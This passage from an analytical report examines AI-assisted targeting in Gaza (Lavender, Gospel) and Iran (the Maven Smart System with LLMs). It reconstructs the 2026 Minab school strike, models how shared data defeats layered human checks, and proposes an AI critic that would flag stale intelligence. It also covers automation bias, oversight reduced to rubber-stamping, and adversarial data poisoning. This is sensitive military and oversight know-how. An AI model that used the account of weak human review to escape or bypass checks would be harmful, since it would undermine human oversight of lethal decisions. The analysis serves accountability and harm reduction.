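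The army rejects this account. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. A spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) said that every target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander. UPI found his distinction between a database and a target list hard to follow, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of suspected members would in effect list potential targets.

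The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with what the army's own officers have said in public. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 gave a lecture about a tool that used machine learning to find new terrorists. +972 Magazine obtained the footage, in which he says "We rank the results and determine the threshold" and adds that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

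The evidence that a program scores people is fairly strong. The evidence that checks were hurried is weaker because it rests entirely on unnamed officers, and the figure of 20 seconds comes from one man describing his own practice. The Guardian's report is not independent confirmation, because +972 Magazine had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

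### Casualty limits set in advance

Two of the officers said that, in the first weeks of the war, the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant whom Lavender marked. It had previously allowed none for low-ranking militants. On several occasions it authorised more than 100 deaths for a battalion or brigade commander. The Guardian's report, reposted by Ednews, describes "pre-authorised allowances" for certain categories of target. Gersten recalled that the American limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

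The IDF denies that it approves strikes by category and says its procedures require an assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The officer who described the 20-second check also said that permission to bomb still depended on a collateral damage check. Staff could estimate the number of civilians in each house individually, as the army requires, and then compare that number with a ceiling set for all junior militants. But a ceiling of 15 allows as many civilian deaths for killing a man who guards a gate as for killing a man who launches rockets, whatever the difference in military value.

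### The Maven Smart System

The American system, Project Maven, began with a narrower purpose. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon launched it in 2017 to help analysts search drone video for objects that might appear for only a moment. Google, the original contractor, did not renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. Palantir later became the main contractor.

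Its platform, the Maven Smart System, now combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and other feeds, more than 150 in all according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026). Newsmax describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed how Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighs the available forces and presents a commander with options. Maven covers more of the targeting cycle than the Israeli tools because it helps choose the means of attack as well as the target.

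Users can also question the system in ordinary language through a large language model. At the start of the war with Iran, that model was Anthropic's Claude, although President Trump had just ordered government agencies to stop using the company's technology within six months. xAI's Grok has since been added to the platform, according to Woodcock and Dorsey's *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

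US officials have made only general statements about what the software did in Iran. A Central Command spokesman told Bloomberg that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", NDTV reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, said that AI had helped shorten processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), a paper by a US Air Force officer.

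The more specific claims come from unnamed sources. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report in which two people familiar with the process said that Maven, with Claude, had generated hundreds of possible targets during the preparations. The system reportedly gave exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The officials it cited doubted that new technology had caused the Minab school strike, though Maven's part in the strike remains in dispute.

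The two newspapers may be describing much the same thing. A point of interest with coordinates and a rank lacks the evidence and purpose that a target package needs, but it already shows people where to look.

Maven's accuracy is poorly documented. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the system recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has changed a good deal since then, and there seems to be no newer public figure. Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war.

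Even a perfect score on that test would not settle the most important doubts, because recognising an object does not reveal who is using it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, gives an example from the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. A book on Project Maven reports that the software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Nobody disputes that Maven had correctly found a vehicle, but Barakat says the men were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has not published the results of a second review.

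Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The timing does not show that Maven caused the rise. A better comparison would require knowing which strikes used the software, and even the number of such strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

### "The analyst still decides"

Armed forces that use these tools can object that people and software have not swapped roles. The IDF makes this case most fully. Its standing procedures require a trained analyst to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification and an operational commander to decide on the strike. An analyst may not rely solely on a suggestion from the Gospel.

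This may well be a correct description of the formal process. A program's suggestion becomes a nomination only when a person adopts it, and adopting it could involve serious work. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) accepts that the Israeli tools could be a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine, if enough analysts investigated each result, but it asks whether this happens.

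The IDF's statements leave some doubt about the role of its software. In November 2023, it acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. It later denied that the tools generate targets on their own. Both statements can be true if software proposes candidates and analysts confirm them, but then it is the analysts who must catch the software's mistakes.

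According to the later account, the analyst must also examine a suggestion independently, using the sources behind it and others "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could follow this rule while checking only the sources the program had used. The IDF adds that the tools produce no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise obtain. The IDF means this as reassurance, but the statement also implies that the program and the analyst draw on the same pool of information.

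The rate at which analysts reject the software's proposals would help show whether they are really checking them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. If analysts reject only 10, at least 90 errors have passed, however careful the written procedures are. If they reject 150, they are clearly doing some checking, though at least 50 of those rejections must be mistakes. An army could publish this rate without naming any targets, but neither the Israeli nor the American military appears to have done so.

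### "Databases always proposed targets"

Sceptics can also object that analysts have always started from existing information. The depot had a database record with a military code long before anyone nominated it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were already encouraging automated searches for no-strike lists in 2009. People made all the mistakes in Belgrade without such software.

This objection is partly right, and software should not be blamed for errors that were already in the records. However, a database record contains an analyst's conclusion, for which a known organisation is responsible, while a Lavender rating is an inference that no analyst had made. The senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war and did not know who they were, which is why the army wanted the program.

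Old records also did less damage while nobody read them. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst who alleged in a television documentary that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Developing a target took so much labour that most errors in the database never reached a commander. A program that can rank the whole database overnight removes that accidental protection, unless someone checks the records as quickly as the program retrieves them.

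### How many nominations arrive

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to the Washington Institute. That averages about 340 a day, within the range of 300 to 500 that Newsmax attributes to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group.

Other counts are harder to reconcile. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok, while NDTV gave a total of just over 2,000 after six days. The sources may be counting different things, such as targets and individual aim points. The claim about Grok needs better support before anyone relies on it.

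Checking can still be possible even when there are many targets. If a careful review of one target takes an analyst two hours, a command would need about 57 analysts working twelve-hour shifts to review 340 targets a day. The New York Times reports that the two main agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. Planners can also review many of the first day's targets in the weeks before a war.

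Software can produce candidates far faster than people can review them at two hours each. NDTV describes an aim of sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour. Woodcock and Dorsey describe an ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, which is a much larger claim. Reviewing that many targets at two hours each would keep 2,000 analysts busy continuously. The same review of Lavender's 37,000 names would have taken 74,000 hours. At 20 seconds a name, it would have taken about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts for one analyst.

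Commanders also adopt these tools partly to employ fewer people. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that in exercises 20 soldiers with Maven did work that had needed 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the 20 produced as many targets as the 2,000, each would have handled 100 times as many.

Pressure on reviewers comes from the organisation as well as the software. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's answer), demands for large numbers of targets, and analysts' fatigue probably all contributed to any hurried checks. The Israeli officers described superiors who shouted at them for more targets. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays the Guardian, reports that before the war several people would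 discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that operators under these conditions end up merely approving the software's output, and that delay is useful because it gives people time to verify and to doubt. They also fear that a fast tempo will gradually change what lawyers regard as a "feasible" precaution. This prediction is weaker for a fixed site such as the depot, where any shortage of time comes from the command's own schedule.

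Speed also affects validation. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more strikes bring success. Former officials in the same article thought that the software had largely worked as programmed and that its users might be unable to keep up.

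### Whether the checker has an independent view

The 2024 accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors an independent check would catch. If Maven labelled 100 objects, the 2024 figure implies that about 40 of the labels would be wrong. An analyst who judged each object afresh, and was right 84% of the time, would miss about six of those errors. If the analyst accepted half of the labels without looking, about 23 would remain. These estimates assume that people and software find different images difficult. If both struggle with the same blurred images, more errors will survive even a careful check.

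A closer look would not be enough to catch the error about the depot, because the program took the label "vehicle depot" from the database. An analyst who checks the label against the database will find a match, much as reviewers in 1999 confirmed the Belgrade coordinates by comparing two copies of the same mistake. To find the error in the label, the analyst would need last month's image of the building, a register of schools or someone who knows the town.

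Some users of Lavender defended their reliance on it. The senior officer said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another user thought junior militants did not justify an officer's time. A grieving analyst might do worse than a program, and the IDF says its tools reduce errors, but it has given no error rate for the older, manual process to compare them with. A program's mistakes also tend to repeat. If it treats civil defence workers as militants, it will do so throughout Gaza, whereas a tired analyst who confuses one man with his cousin may do so only once.

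### When software does the checking too

Machine nomination changes the process most when the later checks are also automatic and use the same data. The Israeli officers described a tool called "Where's Daddy?", which followed a marked man's phone and alerted the army when he entered his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm further technical details. The officers said other software inaccurately estimated how many civilians were in each house.

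Phone data may also have influenced estimates of who remained in an area. In October 2023 the army showed journalists a map of Gaza in 620 sections, coloured by how many residents had left, based on the locations of more than a million phones. Israeli officers said the army used the map to help decide what it could do in each place and which weapons to use. Human Rights Watch warned that cell-tower locations are imprecise and that Gaza's residents had lost the electricity to charge their phones. In May 2024 it also found data that the army had apparently published by mistake, with population figures that matched a census about ten years old. It could not confirm how the army used these data.

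If these accounts are right, one weak source could defeat several checks in turn. A militant might give his phone to his brother, for example. The brother inherits the suspicious record, and when he is at home, the tracking tool reports that the militant is there. If his neighbours' phones have no power, the building looks nearly empty. An officer who listens for a male voice will hear one. Each step appears to confirm the last, but all of them depend on phones, so this is another common-cause failure.

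Maven is also used in the final check, where, according to A News, it analyses the results of strikes. If analysts take the target's identity from the original entry, the assessment will record a strike that destroys the college as a successful attack on the depot.

The hand-checked sample of Lavender's results tested the program rather than the individual targets. A sample of that size gives a fairly good estimate of accuracy. If staff checked 300 results and 90% were correct, the true figure for similar results would probably be between about 87% and 93%. But the sample cannot show which of the unchecked people are errors, and the legal duty to verify applies to each attack. If a command sampled its 900 candidates in the same way and correctly estimated that 99% were military sites, about nine entries would still be wrong, and the commander would not know that number 212 was one of them.

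## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. As with the missing college in the depot example, the records were wrong. American records still classed the building as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Staff had had years to notice the mistake, and there were several checks between the record and the launch.

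### The site and the strike

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the Guard's naval base. Defense One (2026), citing the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, reports that Iran fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of how the building became a target. Commercial satellite images suggest that the school had separate walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

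The school remained close to the base, and both lay within the same walled compound, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from the town. A single record could easily cover both the school and the base if nobody checked each building.

February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When news came that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., teachers telephoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Some parents had done so before the missiles hit the school. Just Security puts the number of pupils still at the school at between 170 and 264.

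Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, while Just Security counted three missiles on the compound, and the Associated Press could not verify how many hit the school. Human Rights Watch (2026) found in satellite images ten places on the base that guided weapons had most likely hit directly, some with small round entry holes. The missiles therefore seem to have hit the buildings that planners chose, which makes a malfunction unlikely and suggests that the error came before the launch.

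The death toll is also uncertain. Iranian authorities reported 156 deaths, according to *Schools Under Fire* (da Mata and Samimi, 2026), and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165. Iranian state media settled on 168. The Associated Press gives that figure as the whole toll, but Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people.

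The best-documented count of the dead comes from Airwars, which spent months matching names to public information. The Associated Press reports that Airwars identified 157 people: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) gives similar figures from the United Nations investigators, with more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

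### What the Pentagon has investigated

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment, the review of a strike's results, which pointed to the same conclusion. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered that stage by early July. A US official replied that a formal investigation, led from outside Central Command, had replaced it and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources disagreed.

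The investigating officer submitted a first report in April, and Central Command has held it since. The US official said the delay was needed to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Cohen's sources said the command let only a handful of officers see what the service members involved had told investigators. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from those interviews.

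The Pentagon appears to have published no findings on the strike by early December 2026, though it took responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike in less than a month. President Trump first said he did not think American forces had hit the school, then conceded in July that old intelligence or a mistake might be to blame.

Nearly everything known about the individual checks comes from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame software, staffing cuts or one another. But they agree on the basic error, and satellite images independently confirm that the site had changed.

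### An old record and a note stored elsewhere

The target database classed the building as a Guard facility. Aydogan (2026), summarising a CNN report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, writes that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets, including the data on the base at Minab, was more than 10 years old. The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

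One age probably refers to the record and the other to the pictures. If so, the pictures were old but still recent enough to be useful, since an image from 2019 should already have shown the walls, the entrances and the pitch. Either nobody examined that building closely, or somebody did and failed to recognize it as a school.

Bloomberg reported that in 2019 an analyst detected changes at the site and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the target database. A US official went further, telling the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The difference matters because identifying the building as a school should have stopped a nomination, while a remark about a new wall is only a reason to look again. In both accounts, the people who developed the target did not know what the analyst had found.

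The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. The rule that only the responsible producer can correct a record may have added to the problem. No public account mentions a change request for Minab.

### Reviews and warnings

Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder. Nobody has explained what these reviews covered. The reviewers may have considered the site as a whole and correctly concluded that it was still an active naval compound, since the neighbouring base was a Guard base. Each such review could also have made the record look more up to date than it was, because it would show a recent check even if nobody had reconsidered the school building for a decade.

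CNN's sources said the platform that staff use to develop targets contained alerts flagging information that needed re-verification. They said senior commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly at the start of the war. Two of the sources cited "expediency" and said the decision contributed directly to the strike.

Analysts could not update every record in time. They began with mobile and more threatening sites and left fixed ones until later. That order makes sense if the main worry is missing the target, because a missile launcher can move, unlike a naval base. But it protects civilians less well, because a building's use can change while its location stays the same.

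An alert about old target information is also easy to dismiss when it appears on many targets. Suppose 400 of 1,000 opening targets carried one, and two of those 400 were wrong because the buildings had changed. A commander who overrode every alert would be right 398 times. The alerts would not show which two buildings had changed, so the alert for the building beside the school would look like all the others.

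The timetable made it harder to follow up the remarks from 2019. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg and other reports, says that negotiations collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The rush helps explain why nobody rechecked the site that week, but the remarks had been available for almost seven years.

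### What each check would have needed

| Check | What is known about it at Minab | What it needed to find the school |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the record | Several reviews left the classification unchanged | A separate look at each building, or the 2019 remarks |
| Age alerts | Commanders set them aside, according to CNN's sources | A rule that stops the nomination until an analyst looks again |
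| Vetting | It is unclear whether anyone requested it | Access to the system that held the remarks |
| No-strike list | Staff knew the list was out of date, a former official says | An entry from a source other than the target database |
| Collateral damage estimation | No public account | A count of people inside the target as well as around it |
| Legal review | No public account of the lawyers' questions | A question about the date and source of the classification |
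| Civilian-harm review | Nobody from the team reviewed the site | A request from the planners, and an independent map of civilian buildings |

Vetting should have had a good chance of finding the error, because it draws on what other agencies know and one analyst had already recorded the change. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first strikes of a new campaign. If the agencies vetted the site, they evidently missed the analyst's remarks.

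The no-strike list, which commands draw largely from the target database, probably had the same gap. Wes Bryant, the former adviser at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be in poor shape when he worked at the Pentagon. The centre had been updating the lists until the cuts stopped that work, and nobody can say whether the updates would have reached Minab in time. But an outside source could have supplied the school's entry, because the school operated openly and was one of more than 30 with the same name.

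The images were reportedly seven years old. If the 2015 edition's limit of 90 or 180 days still applied in 2026, the collateral damage estimate should have used newer ones, though staff may have used the old images only to identify the target. Newer images would not have corrected the estimate unless the analyst also questioned what the building was.

The civilian-harm team had only one member left at Central Command after the Pentagon's wider staffing cuts. Officials told Bloomberg that planners had also decided not to involve the team, whose review was never mandatory but had become routine. In such a review, the team maps the civilian surroundings of a target, estimates who is present and looks for less risky ways to attack. The same officials were unsure whether a review would have been enough to prevent the strike. It would have had a better chance than a second reading of the file,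 provided the team did not draw its map from the target database.

Re-examining the buildings in response to the age alert seems the most likely remedy, because it required no new source inside Iran. The workload was probably manageable too. If half of 1,000 opening targets had old records and an analyst needed two hours for each, the work would take 1,000 hours, which twelve analysts working twelve-hour shifts could finish in a week.

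In 2019 the analyst noticed the changes without the benefit of hindsight. The school is easier to recognise after reading about it, since a barracks can also have a football pitch, and the rows where pupils assemble might look like a parade ground. But even if the case was doubtful, it would have justified a closer look at the separate entrance and at who used it in the mornings.

Even if planners had identified the school, strikes on other buildings at the base next door, a valid target, might still have injured its pupils. To protect them, planners would have had to remove the school from the list of aim points, count its pupils in the collateral damage estimate and consider attacking at night. Because they believed the building was military, they had no reason to check when pupils would be there.

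### Why several checks failed together

The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, reports that investigators found high confidence in the military classification throughout the process. Reviewers who identify a building separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, but if they all read the same database entry, their agreement is no better evidence than the entry itself.

The shared fault at Minab was the classification, which would make this a common-cause failure, like a flood that disables a pump and the backup beside it.

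If 1% of nominations are wrong, 1,000 nominations include an average of 10 errors. Each nomination might then go through three checks, each of which misses 20% of the errors that reach it. If the checks are independent, an average of 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08 wrong targets pass, or one in every 12,500 nominations.

Now suppose that five of the 10 errors lie in a record that all three checks trust. The checks work as before on the other five and let through 0.04 of them on average. But all five of the errors in the record pass, for a total of 5.04, which is 63 times as many. The general formula is:

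wrong targets passed = wrong nominations × [(1 − *c*) × *m*^*k* + *c*]

Here *c* is the share of errors in the trusted record, *m* is the share of other errors that each check misses, and *k* is the number of checks.

More checks of the same kind make little difference when the checks share a fault. A fourth would reduce the total only from 5.04 to 5.01, whereas it would reduce the figure for independent checks from 0.08 to 0.016. A check that used outside information and caught half of the errors in the record would reduce the total to about 2.5. Even if only 1% of errors lay in the trusted record, about 0.18 would pass, more than twice the figure for independent checks.

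With the same numbers, reviewers could become confident in a flawed process. In 10,000 nominations with 100 errors, half of them in the record, the first check would catch 40, the second eight and the third one or two. The falling counts would make it seem that few errors were left, although about 50 would remain.

The figures are invented, and the model is crude because it assumes that no check ever questions the record. If each check had a one in ten chance of catching an error in the record, about 3.7 wrong targets would pass instead of five. Nobody has published the real share of errors that come from old records, but it matters in a large campaign. At the rates in the example, independent checks would pass about one wrong target among the 13,000 struck in the first 38 days of the war, while checks that all relied on the same faulty record would pass about 65.

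### The dispute over Maven

According to Bloomberg's sources, the school site went into the Maven Smart System with its old classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists, which includes assessing how the targets serve an operation's objectives, used to take staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took minutes.

The sources added that some people at Central Command relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It was not clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. People familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They also said that users of such tools often have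 ideas about them that don't match the contract.

Palantir and its critics could both be right, because software can work as its contract requires while its users rely on it for something it does not do. Bloomberg's sources describe staff who had software that recommended targets and who believed it also checked them.

CNN's report complicates this account. If Maven's users could see the alerts that commanders bypassed, they were warned, and the problem was how people responded. If the alerts were in another system, some staff may have taken the absence of a warning in Maven to mean that the record was sound. Aydogan's summary mentions only the Pentagon's "target-development platform", which may or may not be Maven.

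Others put the blame on people and institutions. Officials said in March that an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Just Security. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the American strikes at Kunduz and Kabul. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

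Defense One takes a middle position, arguing that Maven lets the process move faster than people can validate each step, even though policy still requires people to select every target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics also blame overreliance on AI for mistaken strikes elsewhere in the campaign.

The evidence suggests that Maven did not cause the school's misclassification. The error was older than the program's use at Central Command, and the Guard's navy was high on the command's list of priorities, so planners working by hand might well have chosen the same base. It is less certain whether slower work would have revealed the school. Earlier, unhurried reviews had missed it, but an analyst assembling the file by hand would have had another chance to look at the buildings. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven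 that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

### Whether the strike was unlawful

In September 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It said the school was clearly identifiable. According to Bloomberg, the mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

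The UN Fact-Finding Mission classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack, a term that more readily suggests inaccurate weapons or the shelling of a whole district, though the weapons used at Minab seem to have been accurate. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) explains that the mission traced the attack to a reckless failure of verification. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

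Just Security's earlier analysis, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), makes the narrower argument that approving a strike on a fixed site without current, verified intelligence, in a place where American forces could have looked, is itself a breach of the duty to take precautions. On this view, the attackers' honest belief that the school was a naval building does not excuse them. In November 2026, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) returned to whether the available evidence shows a violation in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, followed by a second part on American accountability.

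The alerts matter most to the charge of recklessness. Under the American good-faith rule, a commander who saw a record with no apparent problems and heard no objection has a much better defence than one who dismissed a warning that the record was years out of date. CNN's sources say senior commanders bypassed such warnings across the opening targets. They do not say whether anyone read the Minab warning before overriding it.

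## What an AI critic of an analyst's target package would check

Palantir says it was not responsible for finding faults in the intelligence behind the Minab strike. An AI critic of the analyst's target package would look for such faults. The Pentagon has since added functions of this kind to Maven. Nobody appears to have published a design for a complete critic, but the failures at Belgrade, Kunduz, Hawija and Minab show fairly well what it would need to check.

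### When the critic acts

The critic would start work only after an analyst had built a folder and nominated the target. If it offered suggestions earlier, it would become a recommender, and the analyst might skip the slow work of deciding what each building is for. A critic that examines only finished nominations also can't add new ones.

If the AI critic checks a package only after it is submitted, the analyst already has some reason to defend the nomination. Many analysts would probably prefer to test a draft first. That would catch mistakes sooner, but it would also let them reword a package until the warnings stopped, without learning anything new about the target. A command that allowed draft checks would need to log the drafts.

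The same checks should run again shortly before the attack, since a package that was accurate in January may be wrong by March. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that human reviewers already go over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours to confirm that they are legitimate.

To be more useful than the age alerts before Minab, a warning should identify the doubtful statement in the package, show dated evidence against it, and suggest the quickest way to resolve the doubt, such as ordering one image. The critic should also list the sources it could not search, because people may otherwise take the absence of a warning as approval, as they can when a search of the no-strike list finds no match.

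### The age and source of the identification

The critic has to establish when and how someone last determined what a building is used for. This can be hard because a record may have several dates. Someone may have corrected a spelling last year, reviewed the site as a whole three years ago and examined the building itself eight years ago. In that case, the critic should treat the building's identification as eight years old.

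The program would need the history of each record and the sources of every document in the package. It would start with a statement such as "building 7 is a workshop", find the document that supports it, then that document's source, and continue until it reached an observation, such as a photograph or a report from someone who had been inside. If five documents lead back to one database entry, the package has only one source for that statement. The same method applied to the 1999 Belgrade nomination would have ended at an officer's estimate of a position on a map, with no observation behind it.

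A fixed age limit is crude because buildings change use at different rates. If *r* is the chance that a particular type of building changes use in any one year, the chance that it has changed at least once after *t* years is:

chance of change = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

Suppose that each year 1% of the buildings on the edges of military bases change use. After eight years, the chance that a given building has changed use is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 7.7%. For a type of building that changes at a tenth of that rate, such as a command bunker, it is about 0.8%. The critic could question the building on the edge of the base but not the bunker, even though their records are equally old. These rates are invented. Real rates would have to come from past corrections to the database, which omit changes that nobody noticed.

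Old data is a long-standing problem. The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. People still have to judge whether there is time to look again and whether the age matters for a particular target, since an eight-year-old identification of a dam, for example, is probably still right.

### Signs of civilian use

The program would next check whether any evidence newer than the identification suggests that civilians use a building inside the target's outline. It would need dated images of each building and public information such as maps, business listings and school registers.

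According to Albergotti, the military already had software that could compare satellite images pixel by pixel, but staff usually sent a planned target for this analysis only after a human reviewer had noticed an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone requested it at Minab, and reviewers who had not compared new photographs with old ones had little reason to. An AI critic would first compare images of every nominated building, then send any anomalies to people.

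At Minab, the comparison could have revealed the school. Images from December 2025, about two months before the strike, appeared to show dozens of people playing in the schoolyard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting. Albergotti writes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for an automated cross-check against public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomalies.

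Such a check also affects what the law requires. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) points out that journalists identified the school from open sources alone, which suggests that it was feasible for the military to do the same. A program that searched public sources on 1,000 targets overnight would make it even harder to argue that there was no time to check.

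Public information is messy, however. A school's name may have several spellings in Latin letters, and a map pin may be 50 metres out, enough to show a college where a workshop stands. Staff would also need their own copies of public maps, because typing a target's coordinates into a commercial service could reveal where they planned to strike.

Some of the information may be deliberately false. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that an enemy could corrupt military systems with synthetic images, forged documents and disinformation. It also describes an error in which American forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship. An AI system with access to signals intelligence and open-source data had led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

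In that case, the software helped build a suspicion. A critic would instead use public information only to raise doubts about a target, so a false listing would normally lead to a closer look rather than an attack. An enemy could still register a fictitious school at every depot and keep many analysts busy.

What the signs mean remains a human judgement, since an army may run a college for its own mechanics.

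### Protected sites missing from the no-strike list

The existing search compares a target with the no-strike list. A critic would also check the list against registers from outside the target database, looking for schools, clinics and similar places in or near the target that the list omits. Education and health ministries, aid organisations and allied governments could supply these registers.

The warning would give the site's name, its position and the register that lists it, along with a draft entry for the command that maintains the no-strike list. The command would then decide whether the site qualifies, and whether it has lost its protection because of enemy use.

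Software could also look for protective emblems, an idea older than the Minab strike. In 2022 *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, proposed several uses of AI, including recognising protected symbols. Lewis had worked on the studies of collateral damage estimation for the Joint Staff. Other proposed uses included warning that civilians had entered the area, that the scene had changed since the collateral damage estimate, or that someone had confused the target with another object.

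Most of these warnings would matter in the last minutes before an attack, when a crew or a drone has live video. A warning about target confusion might have helped at Kunduz. Emblem recognition would add less to a package written weeks ahead. A red crescent on a roof could confirm that a building is a clinic, but the red cross and red crescent mark medical services, and schools have no equivalent. The critic also must not treat a missing emblem as evidence that a site is unprotected, because a hospital keeps its legal protection without one.

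### Population assumptions in the collateral damage estimate

The program would first check that the analyst's worksheet lists every building in the hazard area, including buildings inside the target's outline. It would then compare each building's listed type and assumed number of people with the newest evidence, such as observations of who comes and goes.

The critic would also check the hour and date of the planned strike. The school at Minab was open on a Saturday, when an analyst used to a Monday-to-Friday week might expect it to be empty. A local calendar of school days and holidays would be enough to check the date.

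The program could also show how far the estimate depends on a doubtful identification. At the depot, the standard calculation gives eight expected casualties by day if the unlabelled college is a workshop and 188 if it is a college. Suppose the only evidence against the workshop label is its age, which gives the invented 7.7% chance that the building has changed use, and suppose for simplicity that any such change would have made it a college. Then:

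added expected casualties = chance of misidentification × casualties if misidentified = 0.077 × 180 ≈ 14

The total rises from eight to about 22, so even a small doubt about the college adds more to the estimate than the whole clinic does. The added 14 is useful mainly for deciding which building to examine first. It is not a forecast, since the attack would hit either a workshop or about 180 people.

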